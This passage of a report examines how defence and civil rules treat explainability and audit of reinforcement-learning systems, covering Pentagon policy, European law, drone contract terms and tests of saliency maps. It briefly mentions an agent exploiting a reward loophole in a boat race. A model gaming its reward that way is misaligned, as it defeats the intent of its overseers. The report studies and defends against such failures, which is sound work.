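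The "governable" principle requires that engineers build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. An opaque policy can meet this principle if it has a good monitor and an off switch, because the operator needs to see that something has gone wrong but doesn't need to know why.

For AI in weapons, the principles bind the department because the directive incorporates them. Other Pentagon guidance on responsible AI has less force. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six tenets, including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of how the department uses them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog that works for Congress. She says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets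 are a memo and "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that people should implement them.

The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way in the Pentagon. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few for an estimate of the whole department, and the survey did not examine RL separately. Still, a contractor has little reason to build in what the tenets describe if the requirements leave them out.

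Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office meant to help had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan. A council for coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter.

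A newer Pentagon instruction on software, which took effect on 8 September 2026, is a more exact example of a traceability rule. It requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers AI that helps programmers write code, not a policy that flies an aircraft. An equivalent rule for RL would also have to require records of the simulator and the reward function.

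### The revision ordered in June 2026

The Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update to Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, the president ordered another. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the updated directive and requires it to review the directive every year thereafter.

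The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters to bring the military's drone efforts together, but does not mention a revision. This omission is weak evidence, because an article about the headquarters need not cover the directive, and the Pentagon could have revised its policy without announcing it. Based on what is public, the 2023 version is still the one to use, and nobody outside the department can tell what a new version would require operators to understand.

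The White House memorandum requires AI across the national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Steerability means that they can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which for an RL system would largely be done through the reward function and training. Neither definition mentions the reasons for a system's actions. The memorandum neither orders the Pentagon to delete the 2023 provisions on explainable technology nor obliges it to keep them. Unlike the directive, it applies to AI in general, including unarmed systems and planning software.

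It also gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. These methods may matter more to an RL programme than the wording of the directive, since they could determine what counts as enough evidence. However, the agencies may classify them, and outsiders may never see them.

Vincent reports that the new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial capability by October 2027, and that its planners want acquisition powers like those of an armed service. The 2023 directive requires the services, the defence agencies and US Special Operations Command to design understandable interfaces and train operators. It makes other combatant commands responsible only for using weapons properly. If the new command starts to develop its own drones, the directive does not clearly make it responsible for how well their operators understand them, a gap that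 a revised directive would have to fill.

Congress may set its own rules. In June, a Senate committee approved a version of the 2027 defence bill with provisions on autonomous weapons that emphasise human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of such weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The provisions will not be binding until both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill.

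### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, while the directive awaited revision, the Joint Staff approved a new version of the armed forces' targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know of it from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes present practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

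The first of these steps resembles a category the directive already recognises. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The doctrine therefore does not permit something the directive had prohibited. A programme building such a weapon would still need senior review, unless it was exempt or obtained a waiver.

The operator's job changes. An operator who initiates an attack can ask for reasons first and wait for them, but one who monitors a system that has already begun to act has perhaps a few seconds to notice a mistake and stop it. The monitoring operator needs a good display and must have learned in training when the policy tends to go wrong. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not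 supply them.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described current practice as cautious. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says* reports him as saying that the military still relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and human investigation to develop targets, and that there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level". His office has one of the three votes on whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development. These statements do not contradict the chapter, because they describe what the Pentagon does now and the chapter concerns what it may do later.

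### British and NATO principles

The British counterpart is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It is mandatory within the ministry and the armed forces, and applies to suppliers through their contracts. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so it would apply to an RL scheduler for spare parts. Organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of their projects.

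JSP 936 puts into practice principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. Because the principle covers outputs, a British programme has to consider what an operator will make of a particular recommendation. The American "traceable" principle is about the technology, how developers made it and how it operates, which an organisation can largely cover with documents and training. The word "appropriately" leaves room for judgement, so a display that shows an aircraft's planned route together with known radar sites might be enough.

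NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, include "explainability and traceability". AI applications are to be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. Another principle, governability, closely resembles its American counterpart. The principles are political commitments that each ally has to turn into its own rules. They are useful mainly as a shared vocabulary for countries that buy or operate systems together. Neither NATO nor the British ministry makes an exception for reinforcement learning.

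### Rules for commercial operators in Europe

A company running a learned policy in Europe is subject to the EU AI Act, which defines AI broadly enough to include RL. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure. A policy that cools a data centre to save electricity would probably not be high-risk, but one that served as a safety component of the centre might be.

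Three articles deal directly with understanding and audit. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 13 requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop it.

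Article 14 comes closest of these rules to requiring appropriate reliance, because it treats the ability to reject the system's output as part of oversight. However, it does not specify how suppliers should show that overseers will reject the right outputs.

The Act does not apply to systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A supplier that sells the same autonomy software to an air force and to a company inspecting power lines therefore gets no exemption for the civilian sale. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

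In civil aviation, the Act works largely through the sector's own rules, and the most important guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, 2024) distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from "operational explainability", which is for the pilot or air traffic controller using the system. The user should receive understandable and relevant information on how the system reached its result, at a suitable level of detail and at the right time. Applicants should consider what explanation each relevant output needs. An air traffic controller might need no explanation for a routine speed adjustment but a detailed one for a recommendation to send an aircraft through a busy sector.

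This is the most specific treatment of operators' explanations in any of the documents, but the 2024 issue leaves reinforcement learning (RL) for later. It covers supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. The omission is understandable because much of the guidance deals with whether a dataset is complete and representative, and an RL agent has no fixed dataset to examine. Its experience in training depends on its own actions, so a regulator would have to judge the simulator and the reward function instead.

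### Whether any rule requires an explanation of each decision

| Rule | Who must follow it | Does it bind? | Does it cover RL? | Main demand on understanding or audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | US defence department, for weapons | Yes; urgent need can waive senior review | Yes, as an "AI capability" | Understandable interface, auditable technology, trained operators |
| US ethical principles (2020) | US defence department | Yes for weapons, through the directive | Yes | Traceable development, ability to deactivate |
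| NSPM-11 (2026) | US national security agencies | Yes, within government | Yes | Monitoring and corrective action |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | US joint forces | The chapter on the future sets no technical requirement | Not specified | Caution against over-reliance |
| JSP 936 (2024) | UK defence | Yes, as internal policy | Yes | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs |
| NATO principles (2021) | Allies and NATO bodies | Political commitment | Yes | Appropriately understandable and transparent AI |
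| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk civilian systems | Yes, with duties from December 2027 | Yes | Logs, interpretable output, human oversight |
| EASA concept paper (2024) | Applicants in civil aviation | Guidance | Not yet | Explanation suited to the user and the moment |

None of these rules requires an explanation of every individual decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest. It entitles a person significantly affected by a decision to an explanation on request, if an organisation based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The organisation must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right belongs to people such as a rejected job applicant, not to the system's operator. It also excludes critical infrastructure, where a commercial RL controller is most likely to count as high-risk.

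EASA's guidance addresses the need for explanation output by output, but an applicant may conclude that some outputs need none. British policy calls for an appropriate understanding of outputs without prescribing how people should reach it. Under Directive 3000.09, a programme could argue that a clear display, thorough records and well-trained crews are enough, and a reviewer would have little basis in the text for insisting on reasons for each action. An armed force that wants its operators to be able to get a faithful explanation of what a system did will have to include this in the system's requirements.

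## Writing the requirement and the contract

The requirement "the system shall be explainable" leaves open who needs the explanation, whether it should cover one action or the whole policy, how fast it must arrive, and how anyone would tell a faithful explanation from one that merely sounds right. A supplier could respond with a heat map over a drone's camera image, a long design report, or a screen that reads "returning to base". If the army rejects the result, the requirement gives neither side a way to settle the dispute.

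*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense), calls for "measurable and testable requirements" that teams can trace to mission-critical functions. To write such a requirement for explanations, a programme can start by identifying who will use them and what each person has to work out.

### Who needs to know what

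Suppose the army adds a missile to its patrol drone. The needs might then look like this, with illustrative times:

| Role | Question to answer | Time available | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What will the drone do next, and do I need to step in? | Seconds | Trials in which operators using the display predict its actions and catch its faults in time |
| Commander | Should I send it on this mission, and where might it fail? | Hours | Test results from similar conditions and a plain list of known weaknesses |
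| Tester | Does it behave acceptably across the conditions it will meet, and what caused each failure? | Weeks | Repeatable runs, and explanations that hold up when the tester changes the inputs |
| Legal reviewer | Can forces use it lawfully against these targets in this setting? | Days to weeks | Records of how well it tells targets from civilians, and of how a person approves or stops an attack |
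| Maintainer | Has a repair, update or retraining changed its behaviour? | Hours | A version record, and a comparison of old and new behaviour in a fixed set of situations |
| Investigator | What caused this event, and who decided what? | Weeks to months | Time-stamped logs and a replay that reproduces the action |

Only the operator has to act within seconds. If the National Academies committee is right in its opinion that fast tasks depend on the display, most of the money for supporting the operator in action should go to the display, and the money for detailed explanations should serve everyone else and the operator's training and debriefs.

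A display can show some of an agent's reasons. The committee cites an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people accepted or rejected an automated agent's advice. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct acceptances by 11 percent and correct rejections by 12 percent. Then adding the agent's uncertainty raised correct acceptances by only 2 percent but correct rejections by 14 percent. In other studies in the review, information about a system's confidence changed how long people took to decide, so a requirement for the operator needs a time limit as well as an accuracy target.

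Researchers from IBM, two universities and British and American defence laboratories also concluded that the explanation a person needs depends on their role. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* summarises their work, which lists six roles from the literature on interpretable AI and adds that a system should reveal what it does not know. When the researchers asked end users which explanations they preferred, most chose examples for images, audio and sensor data, and LIME for text classification. Buyers should be careful with such findings, because people can prefer an explanation that misleads them.

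The operator may also lack the clearance to see the full explanation. For example, the drone may avoid a valley because classified intelligence places a radar there. The National Academies committee notes that nobody yet knows how withholding part of an explanation affects users. The specification should at least state what such an operator will see instead.

### A requirement that a tester can check

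A requirement for the operator might read as follows (all numbers here are invented): "After the standard course, and using only the operational display, operators shall correctly predict the drone's next manoeuvre within five seconds in at least 80 percent of situations they have not seen before." The testers prepare 100 situations, stop each one just before the drone acts, and ask an operator to choose the next manoeuvre from a fixed list. The operators get 85 right.

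This looks like a pass, but a different 100 situations might have given 79 or 90. To see whether the result rules out a true rate of 80 percent, the testers compare the margin with the variation they would expect by chance. With $\hat{p}$ for the observed rate, $p_0$ for the required rate and $n$ for the number of situations:

$$\frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} = \frac{0.85-0.80}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20/100}} = \frac{0.05}{0.04} = 1.25$$

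At the usual 95 percent level, the ratio would have to reach 1.96. The 95 percent interval contains every true rate for which the ratio lies between −1.96 and 1.96, which here means rates from about 77 to 91 percent. A true rate of 78 percent is compatible with the result, so the supplier has not demonstrated the required 80 percent, although the test has not shown that the system falls short either.

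The contract therefore has to specify whether the observed rate or the lower end of the interval must reach 80 percent. If the lower end must reach it, operators would need 88 correct answers out of 100. Operators whose true rate is 85 percent would reach that score only about one time in four, so a product that meets the requirement would usually fail the test. A test with about 470 situations would raise the chance of passing to 80 percent, which both sides need to know before they agree on a price.

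These figures assume 100 independent answers. If ten operators judge ten situations each, one weak operator can lower the score on ten answers. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same operator, the 100 answers contain about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 73 to 92 percent.

The choice of situations matters at least as much. If the drone flies straight on in 80 percent of them, an operator who always answers "straight on" will score 80 percent without understanding the drone's behaviour. The testers can prevent this by choosing situations so that each manoeuvre occurs about equally often. They should also set a separate standard for dangerous cases, because the 15 wrong answers might include every case in which the drone turned towards friendly troops. To show at 95 percent confidence that operators mispredict fewer than 5 percent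 of such turns, the testers would need 59 correct predictions in a row.

A second group of operators should take the same test with the reasons removed from the display. If both groups score 85, the reasons have not improved prediction, and the army might not need to pay for them. The army also needs measures of reliance, because an operator may foresee a bad action and still let it happen. Predictability may even be the wrong target for a planning system that the army buys for its unexpected ideas, as Andrulis and colleagues argued.

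Requirements for other roles can be easier to test. For the investigator, the army might require that an engineer from outside the company reproduce any action from the stored logs within two working days. Testers could then pick 20 actions at random and watch the engineer try. Pope and colleagues' trouble with graphics processors shows why this is worth testing, since a replay on the wrong processor could show an investigator a turn that the drone never made.

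### Terms that make an audit possible

A buyer can run none of these tests on a sealed box that the supplier may alter at will. The material an auditor needs is mostly the supplier's property, so the buyer has to ask for it in the contract. The Pentagon has general procedures for doing so in the Department of War's *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (2025), a manual that replaced one from 1993. For a learned policy, the contract should secure at least the following:

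- The reward function, with its earlier versions and the reason for each change. An auditor could check it for loopholes like the one in the boat race.
- Access to the simulator and a list of its known errors. The Department of Defense (2024) has an instruction on verifying, validating and accrediting simulations, but testers cannot assess a simulator that they cannot run.
- Training records, including the conditions and opponents the policy met and the runs the supplier abandoned. They show which situations are new to the policy.
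- Logs of what the policy observed, what it commanded and what the operator did, in a format that the buyer can read without the supplier's tools.
- Every model version that reaches a unit, together with the software and the type of processor needed to run it.
- Notice of retraining before a new version reaches the operators, with its results on the fixed comparison set.
- A right to independent tests, in which the testers choose the situations and report the results without the supplier's approval.

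Suppliers will probably resist the first two terms most, because a rival with the reward function and the simulator could reproduce much of their work. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, predicts that the department will press vendors to expose their interfaces and that demand for logging and traceability will grow. It advises contractors to plan their data rights to allow integration while protecting their core models and trade secrets. A buyer could accept inspection at the supplier's premises, or have a third party hold a sealed copy for investigators to open after an accident. The buyer can negotiate either arrangement on better terms before the award, while the supplier still has competitors.

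The September software instruction supports some of these terms. Its clause on recording models and datasets would apply if an engineer used a language model to write part of the simulator. Another clause covers every "AI-enabled capability", which on a natural reading includes a learned policy. It requires the responsible organisation to define measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. The instruction does not list explanation as something to measure, but a programme could make operators' prediction rate one of its benchmarks.

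However, the instruction excludes software developed with research and prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A learned policy may acquire most of its behaviour in those early years. By the time the rule applies, the supplier may have overwritten the old reward functions and discarded the failed runs, and nobody can recover the reasons for undocumented changes. A contract for a prototype should therefore require the records from the first training run onward.

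Operators need notice of retraining because the product keeps changing after the sale, and an operator who scored 85 percent on version 4 may be wrong about version 5. The National Academies committee points out that suppliers can update systems remotely with little notice to the people using them, and it calls for research on quick ways to convey what has changed. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, ask more broadly whether the Pentagon's acquisition pathways can keep pace with systems that depend on changing data and models.

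### What the CCA architecture reveals

Dependence on a single supplier is a related problem. The US Air Force has tackled it for its collaborative combat aircraft by buying the autonomy software separately from the aircraft. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned standard for connecting the two. In the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer provides "flight autonomy", which performs the primary flight functions. Another company can provide "mission autonomy", which handles tactics and the mission. Roughly speaking, the mission software might direct the aircraft to approach a target from the north, while the flight software keeps it stable.

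The standard covers interfaces and reference code. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that the consortium behind it created a development kit for the companies that write mission software, while the aircraft makers integrate that software. In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had put Collins software on General Atomics' aircraft and Shield AI software on Anduril's, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026). Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official page for the standard, lists as a milestone that Anduril's aircraft later switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during a single flight. The Air Force published the standard in July, according to Smith's *Air Force Publishes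 Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (2026).

A common interface helps auditors. In principle, testers could record what the aircraft sent to the mission software and what commands came back, then feed the same recorded situation to two companies' products and compare the commands. After a crash, the record might show whether the mission software commanded a dangerous turn or the flight software mishandled a sensible command. A common interface also makes it easier for the Air Force to replace a supplier that refuses to open its records.

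But the interface doesn't show the reasons behind a command. A learned network and a hand-coded script can send the same order to turn west, and an observer at the interface could not tell which had sent it. The architecture is open in that other companies can connect to it. The Air Force's slides include a "black-box subsystem" inside an open government architecture as one way to build a system. The supplier keeps the reward function, training history and simulator unless the contract requires otherwise.

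The separation may even make the operator's task harder, because it speeds up changes. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* presents rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness" as a main benefit. Open Arsenal is meant to deliver new behaviours to the entire uncrewed fleet at the same time. An update can leave an aircraft safe to fly but change how it positions itself beside a crewed fighter. A pilot who has spent several months learning how her uncrewed wingmen behave might find that all of them behave differently after an update.

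### What buyers have rewarded

The CCA competition gives some indication of what the Air Force is paying for. On 17 June 2026, the Air Force named six companies to a six-year pool for mission software and chose Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI for the first of two six-month rounds. All six must comply with A-GRA, according to Airforce Technology's *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software*. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the Air Force plans to pick a single primary supplier by summer 2027. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* bases the choice of the three on their "ability to meet aggressive schedule and affordability requirements", and the published reasons do not include explainability.

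The contract might encourage explanations indirectly, because the U.S. Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a company provides a combat capability that fits "warfighter needs and feedback". Pilots who cannot tell what their wingmen are about to do could complain, and the company might then lose money. But pilots could also give high marks to software that wins simulated fights for reasons nobody understands. The result will depend on what the Air Force asks them, which the announcement does not specify.

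Inknowvation, a website that lists small-business awards, describes a second-phase award from 2022 for research on explaining the decisions of deep RL systems, with military decision-making among the intended uses. The company was to study feasibility and validate prototype concepts, and was not competing to supply a working system.

Neither case shows explainability deciding an award for an operational system. The Pentagon does not publish all of its solicitations or its scoring of bids, so such a case may exist. But as long as buyers choose on price and schedule, a company that spends a year making its policy easier to understand puts itself at a disadvantage. A buyer can remove that disadvantage by holding every bidder to a tested requirement, such as the prediction rate.

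### The pressure for speed

Several recent Pentagon orders push programme offices to buy faster. The most general is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. It calls for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". The rule is aimed at commercial models and does not fit a policy trained for one aircraft, which has no public release date. But it would affect the language-model agents that the strategy proposes for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". If such a system received a new model every month, operators' test results from the previous model might no longer hold.

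The strategy also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy lists test and evaluation, certification and contracting among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the board might claim the power to waive its requirement for explainable technology, although the strategy leaves this unclear. A term in a signed contract offers somewhat better protection because it still binds the supplier, though the department can always decide not to enforce it.

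A counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 changes the incentives of individual officials. According to Executive Gov, anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must send a signed explanation to the joint task force in charge of such systems. Executive Gov mentions no similar requirement for officials who approve a request. Legal reviewers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system. A reviewer who suspects that a learned policy is unreliable but cannot say why will find it easier to approve the request than to reject it.

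The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Retraining could be such a change, but reviewers can judge that only if the supplier tells them about it and shows them how the behaviour differs. Another of the memo's principles supports the operator's case: delivering a system counts as success only if people can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training and permissions.

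Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created two days later, is mainly meant to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command, but it may also affect how the Pentagon buys autonomous systems in general. The National Law Review reports that the office leading the project will prototype an acquisition process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The services will apparently keep most of the money and do most of the purchasing. On 1 October, the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028.

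The project's leaders set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for consulting Congress on the new command's acquisition powers. According to Vincent, they add in their memo that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The new process could suit explanation tests, because operators would work with developers from the start and could report early that a display confused them. But the public descriptions of the process include no requirement on explanation, so it could also leave such tests out.

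Hegseth justifies all this by arguing that delay also loses lives and advantage. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers, including those in testing and contracting, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy describes military AI as a race and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It proposes to learn through continuous field experiments, with feedback from operators "within days not years". The argument is strong for counter-drone weapons, because a base under attack may be safer with an imperfect interceptor today than with a fully reviewed one next year.

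Critics reply that the strategy sets up a false choice between oversight and speed. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on procurement law, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. It adds that retirements, buyouts and staff cuts are shrinking the acquisition workforce just as the waiver power arrives, leaving fewer people able to judge when a waiver is safe. It also objects that the strategy makes "model objectivity" a main criterion for purchases without giving contracting officers a way to assess it. The requirement that "the system shall be explainable" has the same fault, though the strategy did order benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days, and most demands for explainability include no comparable step.

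Field experiments can supply much of the evidence about results, probably faster than formal trials. They provide weaker evidence about the reasons for a policy's actions, since a policy that exploits a quirk of one exercise area will look good until it is used elsewhere, and each update makes some of the earlier evidence out of date. The critics have a stronger case against waivers than against speed, because a good test of understanding need not take long. At two minutes each, the 470 situations in the larger prediction test would take less than 16 hours of operators' time, and several operators could finish them in a day. Preparing the situations takes longer, but testers can reuse many of them for the next version if the supplier hasn't seen them. Obtaining the logs, simulator and model versions takes the most time when the supplier's contract doesn't cover them.

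## Choosing a method of explanation

A buyer's engineers can compute most kinds of explanation after delivery if they have the logs, the simulator and the trained model. A breakdown of each decision by purpose and a policy that people can read directly are much easier to get if the developer plans for them before training. A programme therefore has to choose its methods early, based on the questions it expects people to ask. A map of influential inputs helps a developer find out what a network responds to, but it doesn't explain to a commander why a drone took the riskier route.

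### Measuring which inputs matter

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output at one moment. For a camera image it is a coloured overlay, and for a list of readings such as speed and battery charge it is a bar chart. The engineer needs the network and a single observation. In the gradient version, the software calculates how much the value of the best action would change if one input changed slightly:

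$$\text{saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial Q_{\max}}{\partial s_i}\right|$$

Here $s_i$ is one input and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest Q-value in that situation. A single backward pass through the network gives the figure for every input, usually within milliseconds. The perturbation version doesn't need the network's weights. The software blurs or masks one patch of the image, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. A 20-by-20 grid of patches requires 400 extra runs.

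Both versions change one thing at a time and can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, deal with this by comparing the output with and without input $i$ for every subset $S$ of the other inputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when the network has only the inputs in $S$. Sixteen inputs have 65,536 subsets, so the software normally estimates the result from a sample of them. It usually "removes" an input by replacing it with a typical value, which can create a situation that never occurs, such as a full battery at the end of a long flight.

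A gradient map can also mark an input that does not affect the decision. Suppose the value of turning left is $10 + 0.5b$ and the value of turning right is $8 + 0.5b$, where $b$ is the battery charge. The map marks the battery as influential because the best value rises with the charge. But turning left is worth 2 points more than turning right at any charge, so the battery has no effect on which way the drone turns. An engineer can avoid this mistake by taking the gradient of the difference between the two values, which gives the battery a score of zero.

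### Testing the stories that maps suggest

When a saliency map highlights a region, people usually infer not only that the region matters to the agent but also why. With US Air Force support, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* how often researchers check such inferences. From a set of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

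They then tested three of their own inferences on agents that played Atari games, using versions in which an experimenter can move the objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known tactic is to open a tunnel through the wall to reach the top rows. The map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel when the researchers slid the whole pattern of bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right, so the brightness depended at least partly on where the tunnel was on the screen.

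The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. To test this, the researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results worsened by different amounts, mostly because it died earlier, but the saliency maps stayed much the same, so someone looking only at them could not have known which change had harmed its performance.

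In the third test, enemies seemed more salient when they were near the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and salience ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, so the pattern they had noticed by eye was absent.

Three cases chosen for their interest cannot show how often such explanations fail, and a claim without an experiment may still be true. The maps may also have been right about the networks, since a map can correctly show that blurring a patch changes the output even when the viewer's explanation for the change is false. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing the situation itself. If a map highlights the treeline, someone testing the patrol drone could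 move the treeline in the simulator, keep everything else the same and see whether the drone's route changes.

Later researchers have tested whether the maps reflect the network at all. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) compared five methods on four games. One check replaced learned weights with random ones, which ought to change a map substantially. The maps from a popular noise-based method depended little on the weights of the output layer, which ranks the actions. The researchers could fix this by calculating the map for a specific action, much as in the battery example.

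Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a different check in *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat*, a Chinese study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft fighting together. They first used a probabilistic model of intentions to find the key decision points in a stretch of flight, then calculated Shapley values for the inputs at those points. They rebuilt the network's inputs based on the results and report that performance held up. They also tested the explanations in simulation by removing inputs. These checks provide stronger evidence than a picture that looks plausible. However, if a network retrained without an input succeeds, this shows that the task can be done without that input, but the original network may still have relied on it.

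### A no-fly zone in civil airspace

The nearest commercial case comes from air traffic control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025; manuscript reposted July 2026) describes a research testbed from an Italian university and an aerospace research centre, not a product in service. One aircraft crosses a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone of 5-mile radius at its centre. At each step, the agent turns the aircraft five degrees left or right or holds its heading. It loses 200 points for entering the zone and gains 200 for reaching the target exactly.

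The researchers computed a gradient map at each step and drew it as bars for six inputs. In the flight they present, the zone's coordinates became most salient between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close by, and the distance to the target was most salient after that. They interpret this as the agent shifting its priority from safety to reaching its goal, and say the late pattern reflects the agent's "confidence in its trajectory".

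The set-up gives reason for doubt because it places the zone at the centre of the grid. If the zone stayed there throughout training, two of the six inputs never varied, and the network could have learned to steer around the centre from the aircraft's position alone, treating the zone's coordinates as a constant. The gradient for those coordinates would then show how the output might change if the zone moved, a situation the agent had never encountered. The map also follows the value of the best action, so it can rise near the zone because every action there is worth less, without showing why the agent turned.

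The researchers could settle much of this by moving the zone five miles to one side and checking whether the aircraft goes around its new position. If the aircraft flies through the zone, the bright bars did not mean that the agent was avoiding it. Mehmeti and colleagues call the maps a preliminary approach and plan to add reward decomposition and counterfactual explanations.

### Splitting the reward

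Once the algorithm has added coverage, fuel and safety into a single Q-value, nobody can recover from the total why one action scored higher. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. Atrey and colleagues list it among the alternatives to saliency maps and credit Juozapaitis and colleagues with using it in 2019 to explain what agents do. The developer names the components of the reward before training, and the agent learns a Q-value for each component $c$. The values add up to the usual one:

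$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

After each step, the algorithm updates every component with its own share of the reward, $r_c$:

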